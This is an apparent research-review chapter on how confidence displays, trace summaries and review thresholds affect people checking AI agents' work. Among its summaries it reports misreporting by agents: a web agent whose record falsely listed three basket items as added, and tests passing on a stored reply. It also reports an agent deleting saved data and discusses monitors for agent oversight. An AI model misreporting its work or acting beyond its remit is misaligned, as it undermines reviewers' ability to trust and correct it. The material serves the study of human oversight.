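| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
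| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The index combines results from different questions, so it doesn't measure how often people accepted wrong answers. It also can't measure how well people sorted answers, because they never saw the answers.

The same people relied on phrases at every level of confidence, including hedges, more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount hedges in Japanese because they are so common. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where most of its confidence phrases were weak. An agent that hedges more often in Japanese may therefore not make people more careful.

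### One score, step scores or highlighted words

A refund draft can contain both a sound claim and a doubtful one, so a more detailed display might be more useful than a single score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) with 192 people, most of whom had a university degree. The participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. They could click the links in its answers or search the web before deciding.

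The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of 48, each with a different display:

- no uncertainty signal;
- one score, which the model stated for its whole answer and the interface drew as a red bar;
- step scores, in a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own stated score;
- highlighted words, with darker red shading on less probable words, the exact figure on hover and a slider to hide weaker highlights.

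| | No signal | One score | Step scores | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with all AI answers | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

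Highlighting words significantly raised overall agreement with the answers, but by about six points whether the answers were right or wrong, so people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A second set of figures in the paper shows agreement with wrong answers rising by 11 points, which would make the highlights look worse. Agreement may have risen because most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities, so an answer with only a few shaded words can look mostly certain.

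The single score did not significantly change agreement, but both it and the step scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably changed accuracy.

### When a display replaces checking

The step scores most affected what people did before answering. People who saw them clicked links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a signal, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often, although they didn't agree with it more often. Twelve of the 48 people who saw step scores did no checking, compared with five who saw one score and four who saw highlighted words.

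Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram itself as a form of checking. It laid out arguments for and against the answer, so the reasoning may have seemed complete. One participant saw no need to verify the answer because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

People probably didn't need some of the searches they skipped. With step scores, people searched after 16% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. People without a signal searched 34% of the time overall, so most of the drop in searching came from right answers. But people with step scores clicked fewer links after both right and wrong answers.

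Less checking did not lower accuracy here, perhaps because checking was not very effective. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and one participant who reported careful web searches still got only half of them right. In the shop, a reviewer could answer the question in seconds by opening the list of sale exclusions. Skipping that check because the draft had a tidy diagram would hurt accuracy much more.

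The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The highlights came from token probabilities, while the single score and step scores came from asking the model. The displays also looked very different, so the diagram itself may have reduced checking, regardless of the scores in it. The researchers used these combinations because each level of detail normally has its own way of estimating and drawing uncertainty. They did not correct the scores for overconfidence.

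### Highlighted words compared with a reminder

In another experiment, highlighting improbable words in an AI's advice made people less likely to accept it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and counted the beans in two pictures of jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers deliberately chose both good and bad advice.

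One group saw words with a probability of roughly 37% to 61% shaded pink and less probable words shaded red. Another saw a fixed reminder to verify the information, and a third got advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Display | Adopted good advice | Adopted bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
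| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

Highlighting significantly reduced the use of bad advice. It also reduced the use of good advice by 14 points, though not significantly, so most of the effect looks like general caution.

Only the reminder significantly improved sorting, measured by the ratio of good to bad advice that people adopted. This result comes from two logic questions, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. No display significantly improved sorting on the bean-counting task, or final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every answer.

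Across both tasks, the researchers judged that highlighting had the least effect on reliance of the three changes. It was also the only one that lowered all three of people's ratings of the advice, which covered its accuracy, its helpfulness and whether it made them more confident. On the logic questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence when they used the advice wrongly than when they used it well.

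Both experiments used token probabilities to highlight words, but agreement rose in the medical experiment, while reliance tended to fall in this one. In this one, people had to answer before seeing any advice, and every page explained that the shaded words were uncertain. In the medical experiment, people saw the AI's answer from the start and could adjust the shading. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

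### Highlighting the code that people are likely to change

Highlights can be more useful if they mark likely mistakes instead of improbable words. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of highlight with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to fix each of three short, faulty programs written by an AI model.

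For each programmer, one program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a probability below about 69%, and one had highlights on likely edits. The researchers had earlier asked other programmers to fix the same programs, and counted a token as a likely edit if at least four out of six people had changed it. Across the three programs, each method highlighted about 200 characters.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
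|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People worked significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. They also added significantly less code with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over no highlights.

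One program converted numbers to base 7 but put an extra zero in every output. The likely-edit method highlighted only that zero. The probability method highlighted ordinary words such as "if" and "return", which were correct.

Programmers changed 65% of the tokens likely to be edited when those tokens were highlighted, compared with 47% when they were not. Highlighting improbable tokens raised the share changed only from 23% to 26%. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that highlights affect behaviour only when they point to something a programmer would plausibly want to change.

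The likely-edit highlights had an unrealistic advantage because they came from people who had already fixed the same programs. A working tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody had corrected yet. The ideal warnings in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment had a similar advantage.

The shop could try this with its own records of which parts of past drafts reviewers changed. If they often correct the refund amount when an order includes a discount, the software could highlight the amount in similar drafts. But such records contain only the errors reviewers noticed, and people can miss errors, as some did with the base-7 program. Deleting the highlighted zero made it pass all the tests, but it still failed on one unusual input the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted code with this fault. People in the other groups made the mistake about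 as often but took longer to submit it.

In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, and most of them disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find the error. One said of such scores, "90 percent or 80 percent, I don't feel too much difference". They also wanted an explanation of each highlight, because shading alone didn't tell them whether to delete the code or add to it.

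### How much support each design choice has

The case against highlighting improbable words is fairly strong. Three experiments, on medical questions, reasoning tasks and code, found that it did not reliably improve accuracy. Its effect on acceptance varied too much for a team to predict how its own reviewers would respond.

In several experiments, people also took hedged phrases seriously, even when the researchers had assigned the phrases at random. A team should therefore use a hedge only when a tested signal supports it. There is less evidence that hedges improve accuracy, and it comes mainly from Kim and colleagues.

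Other design choices depend on one experiment or one paper:

| Design choice | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Write "I'm not sure" instead of "It's not clear" | The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in their effect on agreement or accuracy |
| Keep explanations short | The tests used exam and trivia questions, with no sources to check |
| Avoid step scores if reviewers must open the records | The scores came with a diagram that may have caused the effect |
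| Add a fixed reminder to verify | It improved sorting on two logic questions but not on bean counting |
| Highlight likely edits | The predictions came from people who had fixed the same three programs |
| Test hedges separately in each language | The experiment showed people phrases without answers |

None of these experiments compared a number with a phrase on the same answers, so they don't show whether "57.5%" or "I'm not sure" would work better for the shop. The shop could test this by randomly assigning one or the other to each doubtful draft. It should count approvals of right and wrong drafts separately, and record how often reviewers open the order and the policy before they decide.

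## What do reviewers catch when they check an agent's finished work?

Reviewers miss many of the errors in an agent's finished work, and they often feel sure of the work they wrongly approve. In two recent experiments, reviewers recognised about half of a web-browsing agent's wrong answers and fixed 39% of the hidden defects in a coding agent's programs.

Most of the experiments on confidence displays gave people a single answer to accept or reject. An agent's reviewer may also have to read a record of its searches, tool calls and reasoning, which developers call a trace. For the refund, the trace could run to several pages, and the agent's choice of the boots over the coat might take up one line. The draft wouldn't mention the coat, but it would still look complete, with an order number, a policy limit and an amount.

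*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce this material faster than people can review it. Even a simple question, such as why the agent picked a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out the line a reviewer needs.

### Errors people missed in a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface lists every step it takes, with summaries and screenshots.

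In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in to correct it. The table shows how many attempts ended with a wrong result despite their help.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

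In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent added only two items, but its record listed three as added, and the participant believed the record.

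The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. People judged whether finished answers were right, with three questions for each design:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps;
- a short written account of the answer, with links to screenshots;
- a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
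|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written account | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page. The refund agent's process would look reasonable too, because looking up an order, finding the policy and comparing the dates are the right steps even when the order or the policy is wrong.

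One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find. The participant said the other two designs conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption in the specification to the relevant part of the record. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

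Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web themselves.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary:

g = correction × (average with new interface − average with ordinary record) ÷ standard deviation

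When people recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference of −41 seconds is −0.67 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate differences, and correcting for this brings the estimate to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

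| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

For the two middle rows, the researchers used a version of g designed for paired data.

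Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages also imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came from the right answers, because two people each rejected one when they had only the ordinary record.

With 12 participants, most of these effects are very uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the new interface may not speed up error-finding. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. That rise is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and some people contributed more than one, so a few unusually confident participants could account for much of it. Many participants also redid the task in their own browser, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday use.

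If the rise in confidence is real, the green ticks may be partly responsible. The ticks served as confidence signals, but the researchers added them by hand from the agent's own record. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of ticks made people more confident in wrong answers.

### Hidden defects in programs that pass their checks

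Automatic tests are better evidence than an agent's own report, but people can still read too much into them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two, it had a hidden defect that the checks missed.

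Participants could read, run and edit the code or question the agent. Their work had to pass checks before they could hand it in, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they missed it. Asking reviewers how sure they were would have done little to identify which programs needed a second look.

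Reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Reviewers also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though part of that time went on the repair.

In one task that would be familiar to the shop, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

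Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each hidden defect:

| Furthest point reached | Hidden defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
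| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. They missed defects more often because they ran a check that could not have exposed them than because they didn't check.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share fixed also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after people had seen how their earlier solutions performed. More of their checks were relevant in the second half, though they didn't check more often. The share fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

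### What a passed check covers

A passed check is a confidence signal, and it can fail the first section's test of honesty if it isn't labeled with what it predicts. In this study, a pass meant that the program worked on some basic cases, but many participants took it to mean that the program was right. "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct," one said of the supplied tests and the required check. The study was designed so that about half of the programs that passed at the first attempt were wrong.

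Another participant noticed that the task required the program to ignore capital letters, but the supplied example did not test this. The participant tested it, and the program failed.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but one success may be enough to restore their trust. When a hidden defect came in the task right after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Only six people had the second sequence, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive.

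*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes earlier research in which working developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

Inspecting the tests instead is also difficult. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

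The shop's software might check that the order exists, that the refund equals the price paid and that the delivery date falls within the limit on the cited page. The draft about the boots would pass all three checks, even if the customer meant the coat and the page was out of date. A reviewer who saw only "3 checks passed" would not know what had been left unchecked. Listing the three checks by name would at least let the reviewer see that none of them covers whether the agent chose the right order or whether the policy still applies.

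### Choices the agent did not mention

Agents rarely point out such choices. In the puzzle task that Poelitz and colleagues used, models asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of instructions. A confidence score may not reveal the problem either. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often reported almost as much confidence in a lookalike as they had in the right piece.

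A second model could read the record and list the choices that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for such monitors, with three sets of 100 software cases:

- In the first set, the researchers deleted several requirements from a task's instructions. The monitor had to find the places where the code settled a question that the instructions left open, such as how to score unanswered questions.
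- In the second, they made five changes to a program that altered its documented behaviour but still passed its existing tests. One change made a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning instead of exact matches.
- The third came from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor saw only what came before the objection.

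Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In the real sessions, the monitors cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. This range rose to 37% to 61% when the researchers reorganised each record into requests, actions and responses, with links back to the original text.

Long records were harder for the monitors, as they are for people. Across three of the models, the average success rate with the ordinary record fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

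Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and described five research tasks. In one, the checks on a connection to an outside service passed because the software had reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when it had the added review step. The five tasks were selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

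Newer models may find more of these choices. The benchmark also doesn't measure what people do with a monitor's list. A reviewer could use the list to find the aquarium's residency question, or assume that anything not on it was fine.

### Repeated approvals and declining attention

In the experiments so far, each person has checked a handful of outputs. Reviewers at work may see hundreds, and many agents also interrupt them for permission to run commands or open files.

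Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users may also reject a plan with no errors because they want something different.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

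These results support a product that Anthropic was promoting, an automatic filter that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a warning for any team that sends its reviewers a long series of similar requests. Part of the fall could be because the people who reached 50 requests were quicker to click from the start.

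An agent's approval requests may give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the request was uninformative in 31. The paper gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

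In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more autonomy. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

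Reviews of finished code show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
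| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In January, reviewers approved agents' changes 7 percentage points less often than human-written ones in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' changes 10 points more often than human-written ones, though they had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. The data show that approval became easier to get, but not that more errors got through.

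Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. The survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked what they would do if one part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time. For an AI-written change, 43.9% said they would block it until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. This may still be consistent with the GitHub data, because the survey told respondents which part was in doubt, while a reviewer who reads less of the code will notice fewer doubtful parts.

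### Numerical scores in agent review

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a numerical confidence score helps people review a language-model agent's finished work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for user studies that compare probabilities, labels such as "high" and "low", and behaviour such as asking questions.

Poelitz and colleagues' experiment comes close, but it used worded warnings about single moves. Parakh and Feigh (2026) used a numerical score in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Their 26 participants played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Half saw a score beside each piece of advice, calculated from the probability the adviser gave to its chosen action. However, the advisers were small game-playing systems, and participants made a new decision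 every minute instead of reviewing finished work. The researchers also combined both groups when they analysed behaviour, so the results don't show whether the score helped.

In the study, people often blamed the wrong adviser after a bad game because the result came only after a series of decisions. A reviewer who learns weeks later that a refund was wrong could similarly struggle to tell which of the agent's steps to distrust.

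On the existing evidence, a confidence score on an agent's record could plausibly send reviewers to the doubtful step sooner, or it could lead them to skip reading, as a passed check did for some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes a planned experiment that would help show which happens. Reviewers would see a code change alone, with the agent's raw record, or with evidence extracted from that record, and the experiment would mainly measure how often they approve incorrect changes. The plan does not include a version with a confidence score.

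## How should a team decide what to display and what to send for review?

A team can use the same confidence signal in four ways, each with different requirements for the signal. The team can display the score beside a draft, sort the review queue by score, require review of every draft below a threshold, or have the agent respond to a low score by asking a question, searching again or declining the case.

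| Use | What the signal has to do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Match the real success rate and improve reviewers' decisions | Reviewers trust bad drafts or doubt good ones |
| Sort the queue | Put more of the bad drafts near the front | Reviewers spend their time on the wrong drafts |
| Require review | Keep the error rate above the threshold low | Bad drafts go out unseen |
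| Ask, search or decline | Identify the source of the doubt | Customers get pointless questions |

Sorting is the use least affected by inaccurate scores, because it needs only the right order. System C's inflated scores in the first section sort drafts as well as System B's accurate ones. Even a useless score only puts the queue in a random order, which is no worse than having no score. Displaying a useless score can do harm, though. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, warnings that were barely better than chance made people reject many right moves. A reversed score, which tends to be higher for wrong drafts than for right ones, is harmful whether it is displayed or used for sorting.

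Cognition's *Devin 2.1* describes a coding agent that marks tasks green or red. According to the company, green tasks were twice as likely as red ones to end in a change that the customer merged into their code. Users can also score a long list of tasks before any work starts and give the agent only the most promising ones. The two-to-one ratio supports that kind of sorting, but it doesn't show that green work is safe to accept, because merge rates of 90% and 45% would give the same ratio as 20% and 10%. Buyers can start comparing products with *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents under six headings, including autonomy and control, but has no heading for displayed confidence.

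### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the cost of an error that goes out, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the shop pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $200, including the $120 and the work of correcting the mistake. A review costs $10 and catches 60% of errors. The threshold is 10 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or an 8.3% chance of error, so the shop should review any draft that is less than 91.7% likely to be right.

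The catch rate matters as much as the other two numbers. If reviewers caught only 39% of errors, the share of hidden defects that people fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, the threshold would rise to 12.8%. The shop would then review fewer drafts, because each review would prevent less loss. It would usually do better to raise the catch rate by making the records easier to open.

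Here is the rule applied to the 100 drafts from the first section, 20 of which are wrong:

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review all 100 | $1,000 | $2,400 | $1,400 |
| Review System B's 40 low-marked drafts | $400 | $2,040 | $1,640 |

System A scores each draft at 80%, so the rule sends all 100 drafts to review. System B's better ranking is worth an extra $240.

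An overconfident score makes the shop skip reviews that are worth more than they cost. Suppose drafts marked 95% are right only 80% of the time. Under the rule, a review is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6, which is less than its $10 cost, so the shop skips it. The review was actually worth 0.20 × 0.6 × $200 = $24, so the shop loses $14 on average for every such draft.

This kind of mistake can stay hidden until costs change. System C marks its doubtful drafts 90%, just below the 91.7% threshold, so the shop still reviews them and does as well as it would with B. If an error cost $100 instead, the threshold would fall to 83.3%. All of C's drafts would then skip review, and the shop would miss out on the $620 that B would have saved.

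When reviewers have a fixed number of hours, the shop can sort refunds by the expected loss that review would prevent (p × d × L) instead of by the chance of error (p) alone. If the loss equals the refund, a $500 refund with a 5% chance of error should come before a $50 refund with a 30% chance, because reviewing the larger refund prevents $15 of expected loss and reviewing the smaller one prevents $9.

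The rule doesn't account for reviewers rejecting good drafts. If they wrongly reject 5% of good drafts, at a cost of $40 each, the threshold rises from 8.3% to 9.8%. The rule also uses average losses, which works for refunds but not for actions that could cause damage money can't repair. A team can require review of those actions regardless of the score.

### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error limit

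The rule depends on real error rates, which the shop can estimate only from drafts whose outcomes it knows. A simple method is to try each threshold on a set of labelled past drafts and keep the lowest one at which the error rate among the passed drafts meets a target.

Bacellar tested this method with the learned retrieval score from the section on missing evidence, so an "error" means that the search missed a needed passage. Bacellar randomly split 1,000 questions in half 2,000 times, each time fitting the score and picking the threshold on one half, then measuring the error rate on the other. The table compares the simple method with one that adds a statistical guarantee.

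| Target error rate | Simple: missed target | Simple: answered share | Guaranteed: missed target | Guaranteed: answered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 80% | 6% | 64% |
| 25% | 61% | 68% | 7% | 42% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| 15% | 67% | 35% | 4% | 1% |

The simple method fails because it treats the error rate in a sample as the true rate. If a threshold only just meets the target in the sample, its error rate on new cases is about as likely to be above the target as below it. Trying hundreds of thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that meets the target makes this worse, because it favours thresholds that happened to produce few errors in the sample.

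The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for luck. It finds the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors. With w errors among m passed drafts, the bound is the rate u for which

P(w or fewer errors in m drafts, if the true rate is u) = δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, often 5%. System B's 60 high-marked drafts contained 3 errors, an observed rate of 5%. The bound is 12.4%, so the shop can't be confident that the true error rate is below 8.3%, the point at which review becomes worthwhile. If there were 12 errors in 240 drafts, the observed rate would be the same, but the bound would fall to 8.0% and the shop could let such drafts through without review.

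This calculation holds for one threshold chosen in advance. To search among many, Bacellar used a method that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017. It repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, accepts one only if its bound meets the target, and divides the accepted risk among the steps. With about 500 labelled cases, the search takes nine steps, so a total risk of 10% allows about 1.1% for each.

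The guarantee considerably reduces the share of questions the method answers, especially with a strict target. With a 15% target, the method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of the splits, so it answered nothing in those splits. Bacellar takes this as a sign that the target is too strict for the number of labels available.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- New drafts come from the same mix as the labelled ones, and each is independent of the others. A Christmas rush or a new returns policy can break this assumption.
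- The labels are right. If the labels come from reviewers who miss 40% of errors, a 5% limit on recorded errors allows a true rate of about 8.3%.
- The team built the score on different data from the cases used to set the threshold. Bacellar used the same half for both, and the method still missed its target less often than the accepted 10%.

Even when all of these hold, the limit applies only to the average. If 4% of the passed drafts were about sale items, every one of those drafts could be wrong without breaking a 5% limit.

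### Searching again before sending a case to a person

When a draft gets a low score, a system can look for more evidence before sending it to a reviewer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a system in which a language model judges whether another model's answer is right. If the judge's uncertainty is below one threshold, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a second threshold, and otherwise leaves the case for a person.

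The extra search let the judges settle many more cases. With a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, one small judge, Qwen3-8B, was tested on a set of questions people had typed into Google. It settled 7% of the cases without the search and 82% with it. The gains were smaller when the answers came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. No judge settled more than 53% of that model's answers to questions that need facts from several articles.

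The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches for the best pair. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. Their published error rates stay within the limits, but these are averages over 100 random splits, so some splits may exceed the limits. Another small model produced the labels used as correct by comparing each answer with a reference, so the method limits disagreement with that model. The method as tested also needs token probabilities.

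A second search makes sense for the refund agent when a document is missing. The agent could try the sale terms again or look in the policy records, and call a reviewer only if doubt remained. The search will not always raise confidence, and it shouldn't. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. A second search may also fix only a few cases. In Bacellar's main test, a more expensive search fixed 27 of the 203 failures.

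### Asking a question can make people check less

The agent has to ask whether the customer meant the boots or the coat, because it can't find out by searching. But asking questions has a downside, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found in an experiment with 180 people (*Is That Clear?*, 2026). Each person used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers failed to meet one of the stated requirements.

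| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted right answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check. Their acceptance of the assistant's right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so they did not get better at telling the two apart.

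People were most likely to miss errors close to what the assistant had asked about. In the lock example, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. It followed that choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the deadline was one week. People named the error in 23% of answers when it was in a part that a question had covered, and in 37% when it was elsewhere. Their replies to the assistant also made those parts of the advice more personal, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of being asked.

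In the shop, the customer would answer the agent's question and the reviewer would judge the draft, but the people in this study did both. A note saying "customer confirmed: boots" could still make the reviewer think everything about the boots was confirmed, including the return window. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and running extra automatic checks on the parts a question covered. The note could read "customer confirmed the item; return window not confirmed".

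### The case for and against one combined score

A team that sorts drafts for review needs a single score to sort them by. Combining several signals into that score also protects against relying on one that works only in some settings. In Bacellar's tests, question length tied for the best predictor of failed searches in one of five settings but was among the weakest in another. The combined score was the best, or statistically tied with the best, in all five. A formula trained on one benchmark also worked almost as well on a second benchmark as a formula trained on the second.

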